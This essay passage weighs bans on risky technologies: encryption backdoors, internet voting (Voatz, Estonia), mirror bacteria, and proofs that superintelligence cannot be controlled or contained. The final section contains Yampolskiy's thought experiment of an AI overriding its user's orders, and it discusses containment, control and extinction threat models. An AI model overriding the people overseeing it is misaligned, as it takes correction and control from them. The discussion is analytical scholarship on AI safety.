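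Law enforcement officials have a poor record of judging how much encryption hinders investigations. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40 per cent of wiretaps, and perhaps none. Abelson and colleagues note that surveillance instead became much more effective. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had badly overcounted the phones it could not unlock. It had claimed nearly 7,800, but the real number was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000. Some of those phones may have held the only evidence of a serious crime, so encryption does harm victims, but less than officials have claimed.

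The cryptographers can argue from a narrower premise than "any risk is too much". They can say that the law should not require a system in which one failure would expose everyone, when capable attackers are looking for that failure and nobody can verify that it isn't there. This is a sound argument against a master key, and even GCHQ's experts agree with its conclusion. The police also have alternatives, such as records of who contacted whom, unencrypted backups and hacking a suspect's phone. Levy and Robinson point out that hacking has its own risk, because a government that saves up flaws to use against suspects leaves those flaws unfixed in everyone else's phones.

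The case is weaker against a method that works only when the police physically have the phone. A thief would have to steal phones one at a time, although the manufacturer might still hold keys that unlock all of them. Whether such a method could be safe enough depends on its design. That is why Abelson and colleagues asked governments to publish one, and why Levy and Robinson made transparency one of their principles. Outside experts can't examine what Britain has asked Apple to build, because the contents of the notice are still secret.

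## Internet voting: a ban that most security specialists support

Four of the experts who opposed exceptional access in *Keys Under Doormats* have also called for something close to a ban on internet voting in public elections. In January 2026 they and 17 other computer scientists signed Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026). They wrote that no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure. The signers accept that paper ballots are not perfectly secure either, and they don't want to ban those, so their argument is not simply that internet voting can never be made perfectly safe.

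### What an election has to deliver

People bank online despite frequent fraud because they can read their statements, and a bank can trace a false payment and refund it. Elections can't work this way, because officials must not know how anyone voted. An election has to meet several requirements at once:

- The count must be correct. Officials must record each vote as the voter intended and count it as they received it.
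- The ballot must be secret. Nobody may find out how someone else voted, and voters must not be able to prove how they voted, or they could sell their votes.
- There must be evidence good enough to convince a losing candidate who trusts neither the officials nor their computers.

Some of these requirements are easy to meet if another is dropped. A show of hands produces a count that everyone in the room can check, but the votes aren't secret.

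Paper ballots meet all of them fairly well. Voters can see that the paper shows their choice before they put it in the box, the box mixes the papers, and anyone who doubts the result can ask for a recount. Officials can also check a computer's count by drawing ballots at random and comparing each one with the computer's record of it. If the computer reports a 55 to 45 per cent win in a race that was really a tie, it must have recorded at least 5 per cent of the ballots wrongly, so the chance that 59 random ballots all match is below 5 per cent. For a 51 to 49 result, officials would need about 300 ballots, however many people voted.

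The 3/*n* rule, which failed for break-ins, works here because officials choose the ballots at random after the votes are in.

### Infected phones, distant attackers and no paper

Malicious software on a voter's phone can display the candidate the voter chose but send a vote for another. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the software can change the vote before the phone encrypts it. Hackers or dishonest employees can also change votes on the server that receives them. Some election offices print the online ballots and scan them with the others, but the printout shows only what the office's computer received, and the voter never sees it. The 21 signers worry most that a single attacker, anywhere in the world, could use these weaknesses to change a very large number of votes.

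Some companies store votes on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. If a vote is changed on the voter's phone before it is stored, the blockchain preserves the wrong vote.

### What the National Academies recommended

The most influential statement on the subject is *Securing the Vote* (2018), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It recommends against returning marked ballots in American elections over the internet or any network connected to it, including by email or fax. It would allow officials to send blank ballots to voters online if they protect the voters' privacy and the ballots' integrity.

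The recommendation applies "at the present time" and until "very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" have been developed and put into use. The committee therefore proposed a conditional ban, though it did not say how robust the guarantees must be. It found that online voting could not be made "adequately" secure, a much lower standard than perfect safety.

The committee also found "no realistic mechanism to fully secure" the computers that record and count votes, including those at polling stations. It recommended paper ballots and random checks, which can reveal a wrong result even if someone has hacked every computer involved. If the impossibility of full security were enough for a ban, the committee would have had to recommend counting every vote by hand.

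The 2026 statement is more pessimistic about future technology, but its signers allow that someone may someday find a solution. They describe decades of failed attempts but have no proof that every attempt must fail.

### Voatz

Voatz, a Boston company, made the first phone app that Americans used to vote in federal elections. West Virginia offered it in 2018, mainly to soldiers and other voters overseas. By early 2020 the company counted more than 80,000 votes in over 50 elections, according to Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020).

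The company kept the details of its system secret. When a University of Michigan researcher examined the app in 2018, Voatz reported it to the authorities, and the FBI investigated the researcher. For the first public study of the app's security, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, in *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, therefore worked without the company's help. They took apart the Android app, wrote their own server to imitate the company's, and held mock elections on it, so that they never touched a real one. They found that:

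- someone who controlled a voter's phone could read, block or change the vote without the voter noticing;
- someone who controlled the company's server could do the same to any vote that passed through it, because the app never checked that its vote had reached the blockchain;
- someone who could only watch the network traffic might still work out how a person had voted, because the length of the encrypted message depended on the candidate.

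The researchers couldn't see Voatz's real server, which might have had protections they didn't know about, so they assumed that the parts they couldn't see worked as well as possible. The study shows what an attacker could have done, but provides no evidence that anyone altered a real vote.

According to the 2016 book *Real-World Electronic Voting*, capable independent experts have found serious flaws in practically every electronic voting system that they have publicly examined after its use in real elections. However, nobody has a comparable base rate for stolen elections.

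### Twenty years of online voting in Estonia

The best evidence in favour of internet voting comes from Estonia, which has used it since 2005. In the local elections of October 2025, 270,818 of 594,117 voters (46 per cent) cast their ballots online, according to the official election site, Valimised.ee.

Estonians can vote online from a computer with their national identity card. The computer encrypts the vote and the card adds a digital signature, much as a postal voter puts a sealed ballot inside a signed envelope. Officials check the signatures and remove them before they decrypt the votes. People can vote online as often as they like, and only the last vote counts. If a woman's husband stands over her while she votes, she can vote again when he has gone out, or replace her online vote with a paper one at a polling station.

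In *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014), Halderman, Hursti and colleagues studied Estonia's 2013 local elections. Four of them watched officials run the servers, and the team read the published code, reviewed nearly 20 hours of official video and built a copy of the system in a laboratory. They saw election workers type passwords in view of a camera and prepare the voting software on a computer with a shortcut to a gambling site. When a fault stopped the workers from copying the results to a disc, the workers used somebody's personal memory stick.

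In a mock election on the laboratory copy, the researchers changed votes on voters' computers and on the machine that counted them. They advised Estonia to stop using the system. Better discipline would have prevented the lapses with passwords and memory sticks, but the researchers thought the main weakness was the design, which required everyone to trust the computers and the staff.

Estonia introduced a new system in 2017. RIA's *I-voting*, a review of the past 20 years by the state agency that helps run the system, says that nobody detected any attack on election systems during the European election of 2024. This is good news, but it is weak evidence that the system is secure, because the worst attacks are the ones nobody would detect. Even if every successful attack had been detected, 15 elections without one would show only that the chance of an attack succeeding was probably below 20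 per cent per election. When a reader asked about Estonia, one of the signers of the 2026 statement acknowledged that the country has a lot of experience of resisting Russian cyberattacks, but added that past success doesn't guarantee future success and that the United States has no universal digital identity card on which to build such a system.

### Letting voters check

Estonia lets online voters check their votes. *Estonian Voting Verification Mechanism Revisited* (Muş, Kiraz and colleagues, 2016) explains that the country introduced this check after its 2011 election, when a student wrote software that could block or change votes. The voter points a phone at a code on the computer screen, and an app shows which candidate the server has recorded. An attacker would then have to infect both devices or get round the check. Halderman and colleagues found that an attacker could get round it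 by letting people vote and check normally, then replacing their votes later. This was possible because Estonia allows people to vote again, to protect them from coercion.

Nearly 10 per cent of online voters checked their votes in 2024, according to RIA. If malicious software had changed 5 per cent of the online votes in October 2025, that would have been about 13,500 votes. If one in ten of the affected voters had checked in time, about 1,350 people would have seen the wrong name.

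Cryptographers have designed more ambitious systems, called end-to-end verifiable, in which voters can also confirm that the final count includes their votes and anyone can check the total. The National Academies committee considered such methods necessary for secure online voting but not sufficient. The 21 signers argue that the checks add no useful security because few people will use them and the checking app may itself be infected. A voter who detects fraud also can't prove it to anyone, and officials can't cancel an election just because some voters say their phones showed the wrong name.

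The signers are too dismissive of these checks in the case of large frauds. Officials could hardly ignore 1,350 complaints, and investigators could examine the computers they came from. But a close race might be decided by 300 votes, and then only about 30 people would notice. A losing party could easily find 30 supporters to make the same complaint falsely. Officials may learn from these checks that something is wrong, but they can't use them to find out who really won, as they could with a box of paper ballots.

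### Paper ballots are imperfect too

Postal voters fill in their ballots at home, where a relative or an employer can watch or pay them, and some ballots arrive too late to count. People also use postal ballots to commit fraud. In 2018 a candidate for Congress in North Carolina seemed to have won by 905 votes, but the state ordered a new election after investigators found that a political operative had paid people to collect postal ballots illegally.

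The Princeton CITP statement says that people who try large-scale postal fraud are typically caught and convicted. Nobody can be sure of that, since undetected frauds don't appear in the records. A better reason to expect large postal frauds to come to light is that they need many people. Suppose each dishonest helper can change 50 ballots and has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed. Changing 10,000 votes then takes 200 helpers, and the chance that at least one is exposed is about 87 per cent. A hacker who could change the same 10,000 votes alone would face only the 1 per cent risk.

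One attacker's ability to reach many votes is not enough to justify a ban, though, because a hacker could also infect many of the machines that scan paper ballots.

| How people vote | Could one attacker change many votes? | Could officials find out and correct the result? |
|---|---|---|
| On paper at a polling station, with random checks | Yes, by hacking the scanners | Yes, from the paper |
| On paper by post | Not easily, as it takes many helpers | Often, though they may have to repeat the election |
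| On a polling-station machine without paper | Yes, after getting into the machines | Perhaps not |
| Online | Yes, from anywhere | Perhaps not |

Online voting can fail in a way that is both large and hidden, which is worse than the size of the failure suggests. If officials discover a fraud, the country has to repeat an election, but if they don't, the wrong people govern for years and nobody learns how to prevent the next fraud. Unlike in industries that learn from their accidents, the risk therefore won't necessarily fall with experience.

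This supports the premise that the law should not permit a voting system in which one attacker could change the result undetected, if voters have a workable alternative that avoids this. That premise is narrower than "no risk is acceptable". It would also forbid paperless polling-station machines, which many American states bought after the disputed presidential election of 2000, but it would allow postal voting. Together with the premise about safer alternatives, it makes a good case against offering online voting to everyone in a country where most people can easily vote on paper.

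### Voters who can't easily use paper

Some people can't easily vote on paper. A blind voter may have to give up secrecy by telling somebody else how to mark the ballot. A soldier on a remote base may not get a ballot back in time. Sending blank ballots online, as the National Academies committee allows, means the soldier's ballot has to travel by post only one way. It also lets blind voters fill in the ballot with software that reads it aloud, but they still have to print it, and someone who can't use their hands may need help to post it. Many polling stations have machines that help disabled voters mark a paper ballot, but only people who can get there can use them.

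For these voters a ban can mean losing their vote or their privacy, so a small exception may be justified. Keeping the exception small also limits what an attacker can gain. In West Virginia's 2018 general election, 144 people voted with Voatz. Switching all their votes would have changed the gap between two candidates by at most 288, but the state's Senate race was decided by more than 19,000. Officials could publish the number of online votes in every race and treat a result as doubtful if the winning margin was less than twice that number. In Estonia, by contrast, switching one in ten of the online votes cast in October 2025, or 27,000 votes, would have been enough to overturn a national lead of 9 percentage points.

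Advocates of an exception should still count stolen votes as worse than lost ones. If 250 postal ballots arrive too late to count, and they favored the leading candidate 55% to 45%, that candidate's margin shrinks by 25 votes. It shrinks by 500 if a hacker switches 250 of the candidate's votes to the opponent.

The exception also has to stay small. In February 2026, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, opposed a Maryland bill to allow voters to return ballots online in municipal elections. A city that offered this to all its voters could not limit the damage as West Virginia did.

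### Estonia's court rules out phones

In October 2026 Estonia's electoral committee decided to let people vote by phone in the 2027 parliamentary election. Its chair said most members thought the risks had fallen far enough, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026). The Supreme Court considered complaints from two election observers, one of them from a campaign group, and overturned the decision on 27 November.

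*Riigikohus tühistas otsuse mobiilhääletuse korraldamiseks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that Estonia's Supreme Court objected mainly to distributing the voting app through Google's and Apple's app stores. The stores can alter the files, Estonia can't realistically enforce its election law against them, and even the official auditor could check only part of what they do. The court held that an election looks fair only if tampering with the app is "practically" excluded, and that the appearance of unfairness can damage trust even if nobody tampers. It also thought that phone voting would raise turnout only slightly, and that the committee had not shown that this benefit outweighed the risks.

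The judges left voting by computer in place. This is hard to defend on security grounds alone, since an attacker can infect a voter's computer as well as a phone, and the judges might struggle to show that tampering is practically excluded on a computer. But the state itself distributes the computer program, and the law requires it to offer one where technically possible. Banning the program would also force nearly half of Estonia's voters to change how they vote, whereas people who had hoped to vote by phone can still use a computer or paper.

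## Mirror bacteria: a proposal to forbid something before it exists

Estonia's judges ruled out voting by phone before anyone had voted that way. A ban on mirror bacteria would come at an even earlier stage, because nobody has made one yet. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) says that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

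### The case for never making them

The proposal to forbid them came in December 2024 from 38 scientists in ten countries. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue as follows:

- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.
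- The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably do much less to mirror ones, which could spread like an invasive species.
- Nobody could rely on containment. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories, and built-in biological safeguards can fail through evolution or human error. Even a well-contained strain would help other people make one without safeguards.
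- Nobody could reverse a release. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but no one could deploy them across the world's ecosystems.
- The benefits would be small, because people can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

They conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerges that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. Until then, they want governments not to permit research with that goal and funders not to pay for it. They say they can't rule out the worst case, but they don't say how likely it is. Most of them at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

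Some of the 38 had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had worked toward mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. A group of scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

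Supporters had once thought such cells would be unusually safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church, later one of the 38, and the writer Ed Regis had proposed that mirror life would contain itself because it would not interact with other life. That lack of interaction is now the main reason for alarm, because other life may be unable to attack mirror cells. Scientists who give up their own project deserve a hearing, because they are arguing against their own interests. But their change of mind shows how easily people can reach opposite conclusions about an organism that nobody has observed.

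### Which premises carry the argument

In an interview with Stanford University (2024), Mark Davis, another of the 38, came close to arguing simply that nothing short of perfect safety will do. He said there was "no guarantee" that people would have immunity to a mirror organism, or that it wouldn't eat up everything in the ecosystem. He admitted the second point was "probably pushing it", and then asked, "why go there?"

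A new variety of wheat can't be guaranteed safe either. Davis's question is the better argument because it points to how little anyone would gain from mirror bacteria. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, goes further in *Risky Business*, claiming that a mirror organism offers "no practical benefit".

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose mirror bacteria would save $10 billion in total by making mirror drugs cheaper to produce. Suppose also that a release would kill half of humanity, about 4 billion people, and that a regulator values preventing each death at only $1 million. The loss from a release would then be $4,000 trillion, so the expected loss would exceed the saving if the chance of a release were above one in 400,000. If a release killed one person in 1,000, the threshold would be one in 800. Nobody has the evidence to show that the risk is below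 one in 400,000, and it would be hard to show even that it is below one in 800.

The premise about ruin applies because people could not learn from a first release in time to try again. The case also fits Gardiner's precautionary principle unusually well. Nobody has reliable probabilities, people would give up little by being careful, and the worst outcome would be unacceptable. Critics of the proposal mostly dispute whether the case meets his remaining condition, that the threat be realistic.

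A ban would also displace nobody, and it would not lead to a harmful substitute, as happened in Germany when coal replaced much of its nuclear power. Drug companies would keep making mirror molecules by chemistry, as they do now.

In 1980 the social scientist David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, control is easy, but nobody knows what the technology will do. By the time people know, companies and customers depend on it and control is expensive. A ban on mirror bacteria would impose control early. No company would have to close factories or reprint labels, and creating the bacteria would take large investments and major advances, so refusing to fund the work would have a real effect.

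Acting so early means deciding with little evidence. Mirror bacteria have no accident record, and choosing a reference class is difficult. Invasive species and ordinary microbes that escaped from laboratories are possible comparisons, but the argument for the ban is that mirror bacteria would differ from both.

### A danger that nobody has observed

Critics object that the danger is an inference. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, records individual scientists' doubts without endorsing them. One said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Others asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, and whether predators might eat them after all. Ireland adds that immune systems identify microbes partly by their glycans (chains of sugars), which vary in handedness between species, so a mirror microbe might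 be easier to detect than the warning suggests.

Adamala and colleagues accept that their analysis is uncertain, but argue that even a mirror bacterium that could infect few species and live in few places might do irreversible harm. They also have some indirect evidence, such as experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies. This evidence makes the danger plausible, but not probable. A plausible danger is enough to justify a ban when the break-even probability is one in 400,000, but the same reasoning would be a poor guide to research with large benefits.

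Experts agree more about the danger than about a ban. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports that John Glass, one of the 38, has said "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes polls at an October 2025 workshop that drew about 125 people, including biosafety officers, scientists and congressional staff. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms "at this stage", 27 per cent said yes, 31 per cent no, and 42 per cent were unsure. Over a third didn't know how risky creating mirror life would be, though nobody chose "not risky at all".

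Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list as a point of consensus that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. The poll doesn't show a consensus for a legal ban. Some who voted no may think that nobody should make mirror organisms but that it is too soon for a law, since 80 per cent of participants thought governments should already be considering regulation.

### Where the ban would stop

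Another worry is that a ban would spread to useful chemistry. Companies are already testing mirror molecules in patients with anaemia and some cancers, because the body breaks these molecules down slowly. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises an expert meeting held by its science office in January 2025, warns that this work could stop if a ban covered everything people call "mirror life". Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, accepts that the risks are worth considering but argues in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early".

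Adamala and colleagues recommend no new limits on making mirror molecules for other purposes. But their ban would cover some chemistry, because it would stop anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They also want governments to consider monitoring sales of some ingredients.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror one could make mirror proteins for medicine and research. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build one. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), he calls for an effort to bridge the divergent views. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu thinks mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature.

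If mirror organisms are as far off as Zhu describes, a ban is less urgent, but it also gives up less, since nobody was about to make one. Zhu's objection is stronger for mirror ribosomes. The case against the organism depends on its benefits being small, and a mirror ribosome has uses of its own. Anyone who wants to ban the ribosome has to show how much closer it would bring the organism, and experts at the National Academies workshop disagreed about that. One suggested that the ribosome might be a red line, while another thought that significant technical hurdles might remain beyond it.

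Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes but could accept them if nobody used them in a cell. The workshop that Gillum and colleagues describe proposed "evidence gates" for such intermediate work. These are milestones set in advance at which officials and biosafety committees would review the risks and benefits before the work continued.

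### Would others obey?

Participants in the British meeting acknowledged that an international agreement to control the research "could, of course, be ignored by bad actors", according to the meeting's notes, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026). Gillum and colleagues add that research could move to countries with weaker oversight.

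Unlike encryption software, which criminals can download, a mirror bacterium would have to be built. If well-funded public laboratories don't do the work, anyone who ignores the ban will have to solve the hard problems without results to copy. Adamala and colleagues want rules that leave several difficult, expensive steps in the way. This makes a secret project less likely, though it does less to stop a government with money and patience. Such a government would have little to gain, since its own people and crops would be in danger too, but governments have built reckless weapons before.

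Inspectors would also need a way to detect violations, and current disease surveillance would miss mirror life. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test based on the twist of the light from dyes that attach to a cell's molecules. They point out that researchers could develop the test using ordinary cells, without needing a mirror organism.

### What funders and governments have done

In 2025 many organisations endorsed some version of the proposal. Signatories at a conference on the future of biotechnology stated that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Germany's biological safety commission backed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues in September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not support work aimed at mirror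 life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life, and in March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a briefing on it. Fady was still disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium on research that would lead directly to mirror life. He considered the moratorium "a simple ask".

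In July the United States moved from statements to rules. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could make biological agents dangerously more harmful, and a footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". A federal agency had funded a project to build mirror cells seven years earlier. Scientists who break the policy can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

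The policy is a partial ban. It doesn't forbid a company from making mirror bacteria with its own money, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous research that others pay for. Purely computational work remains legal in most cases. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

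### How could the ban ever end?

Participants in the British meeting thought that people wouldn't understand many of the risks of mirror life "unless it comes into being". If so, scientists may have to break the ban to get the evidence needed to lift it. Regulators can allow a small fleet of driverless cars and count the crashes, but even a small trial of an organism that copies itself could cause the whole disaster if the organism escaped.

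Scientists can study some of the questions without making the organism. Adamala and colleagues suggest research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* used computer models to examine whether existing drugs would work, with discouraging results. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of further experiments that would not bring mirror life closer. He says these experiments could show that the risk "is, or isn't, as high as we thought".

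But reassuring results from such experiments might not be enough. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things: mirror bacteria get out, they survive in the wild, predators and viruses fail to control them, and immune systems fail too. If each independently has a 50 per cent chance, the total risk is about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much evidence it would take to bring the risk below the earlier break-even figure of one in 400,000.

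| What experiments have cut to a 1 per cent chance | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 16 |
| Immune systems fail | 1 in 800 |
| Immune systems fail; bacteria survive in the wild | 1 in 40,000 |
| Both of these; predators and viruses fail | 1 in 2 million |

Only the last row is below the threshold, and survival in the wild is hard to study with molecules alone. But the conditions may not be independent. Immune systems and predators might fail to stop mirror bacteria for the same reason, so finding that ordinary life copes well with mirror molecules could lower several of the chances at once. A large benefit unavailable any other way would also help by raising the threshold.

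The ban's supporters could make its condition more meaningful by specifying which results would reopen the question and who would judge them. The current wording, "compelling evidence," specifies neither. The American policy requires a review at least every four years, but it sets no test that mirror organisms could pass.

Somebody also has to pay for the evidence. Regulators can usually leave that to the manufacturer, but mirror bacteria have no manufacturer, and much of the interest in testing the danger comes from people who already fear it. One participant in the National Academies workshop called for a research agenda to narrow the disagreement among experts. If sceptics helped choose the experiments, both sides would have more reason to accept the results.

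If the evidence never comes, the ban becomes permanent in practice. That is tolerable for mirror bacteria, because people would lose only the small benefits they were already giving up, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence could mean giving up much larger ones. A ban on mirror ribosomes would need clearer conditions for lifting it, since patients might be waiting for drugs that these ribosomes could help make.

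## What proofs of impossibility show about AI

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that people can't make advanced AI safe, or at least can't check that it is, whereas nobody has offered a mathematical proof that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. If the AI proofs are correct, no amount of money or effort will remove the risk completely. But the case for a ban depends on how large the risk is, and most of these proofs show only that it is above zero.

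### Safer AI, but never safe AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has spent more than a decade on the question of whether people could control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reviews results from many fields and concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", never "100% Safe AI". His argument comes down to this:

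1. People can reduce the risk from a superintelligence but can't eliminate it.
2. A superintelligence that people don't fully control could cause human extinction.
3. Where extinction is possible, anything short of complete safety is not enough.
4. So nobody can make a superintelligence safe enough.

The third step is the bridge premise again, limited to extinction. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the paper, says that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". Demanding perfect safety against extinction is far more reasonable than demanding it from lifts. Taken literally, though, the demand has the same problem as counting ruin as an infinite loss, because a ban on AI could also carry a tiny chance of extinction.

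Yampolskiy supports the first step partly with short proofs. One aims to show that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. If a person could predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This does show that nobody can predict every decision. But a beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will win and won't damage the board. Safety depends mostly on predicting outcomes like these, and Yampolskiy accepts that his proof doesn't rule out statistical predictions.

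Yampolskiy's idea of control is also demanding. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. The car could stop at once in the middle of the motorway or pull over at the first safe place. It could also guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop, or decide, without being asked, that the passenger would benefit from a workout and stop at a gym. He argues that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people who keep control can give disastrous orders, and an AI that overrides bad orders has taken control away from them.

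On this definition, people would have lost control even if a superintelligence looked after them well. Yampolskiy compares them to babies, who are better off with parents but aren't in charge, and he says losing control isn't necessarily an existential risk. So even a complete proof that people can't control a superintelligence wouldn't establish the second step, about extinction.

### A hundred years without a bug

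In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Yampolskiy gave a simpler version of the argument. Asked how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years, he compared controlling it to building a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, then keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He added that someone whose bank account is hacked can get a new password and card, whereas nobody can recover from extinction.

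Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models in *Why They Disagree* to break arguments from this podcast into their premises. They found that Yampolskiy leaves one premise unstated, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. This is almost certainly true, so listeners will readily supply it. He does state the premise that needs defending, which is that guaranteeing permanent safety is equivalent to having no bugs at all.

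Most bugs don't kill anyone. If a system has 10,000 bugs, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of ever causing extinction, the total risk is about 1 per cent. Most people would consider that far too high, but it is nowhere near the 99.99 per cent or more that the podcast's host attributes to Yampolskiy. To get from "there will be bugs" to "we will almost certainly die", he needs reasons to think that at least one bug will be fatal and that nobody will catch it in time.

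Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would keep learning and changing itself, that hostile people would interfere with it, and that defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness. But these are claims about how AI will behave, and other experts dispute them. Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and no theorem about software settles either question.

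An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), proposes a more general "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system will eventually fail. It supports this with a long list of picked locks, forged signatures and hacked computers. Despite its name, the claim is a generalisation from history, and it gives no failure rate. As with reactors and lifts, a system that is sure to fail eventually might last a year or a billion years.

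When Info-Tech Research Group asked Yampolskiy why he didn't put the risk at 100 per cent, he answered that one of his proofs might be unsound.

### Research, a pause or a ban

Yampolskiy has drawn different practical conclusions from the same argument. His 2022 paper calls for more money for safety research and says governments should consider "limited moratoriums" and partial bans. The publisher's announcement of his 2024 book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, repeats these suggestions but begins with a warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. By September 2026 he was telling the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a pause is not enough and that the ban on general superintelligence must be permanent. He would still allow narrow AI, which does specific jobs such as searching for cures for particular diseases.

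These conclusions need different premises. The 2022 paper says that safety research can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts", and that this is much better than doing nothing. That is a good reason to fund the research only if partial safety is worth something, which the same paper denies for existential risks. The demand for proof of control looks like a conditional ban, but it is a permanent one if Yampolskiy is right that no such proof can exist.

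He may simply have become more worried as AI improved. But people who cite his work tend to use its strongest version. The Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* cites the 2022 paper as the reason "we now know" that the control problem has no solution. That paper relies heavily on quotations and informal arguments, and few of the results it collects are theorems about AI. The most rigorous result comes from the theory of computation.

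### The halting problem

Some programs finish their work and stop, while others run forever, for example because they are stuck in a loop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, which of these will happen. The proof assumes that such a checker exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a checker always answers correctly whether a given program will stop on a given input.
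2. Use it to write a contrary program. This takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is "it stops", the contrary program loops forever. If the answer is "it runs forever", the contrary program stops.
3. Now give the contrary program its own text. If the checker answers that it stops, it runs forever. If the checker answers that it runs forever, it stops.
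4. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. For instance, no program can always tell whether another program correctly identifies prime numbers.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program that runs in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, we could write a second program that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program does harm if and only if the first one stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

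For example, the first program could search through the whole numbers for an exception to an unproved mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. The checker would have to prove or disprove the conjecture to know whether the second program is dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a perfect container as one that stops a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program and receive any input from the world. A perfect container would then need a harm checker that works for every program, which is impossible, so the container can't exist either.

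### Programs that people can check

The theorem is correct, but it covers only checkers that must handle every possible program. Yampolskiy noted this limit in 2020, writing that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Engineers can choose to write a program that is easy to check and refuse to run any others. Yampolskiy's example of a fully controllable AI is a program that plays noughts and crosses.

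*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes this objection in detail. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do, and have formally proved that some complicated ones work correctly. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applies the halting problem to armed robots, also points out that an algorithm may give the right answer for some programs.

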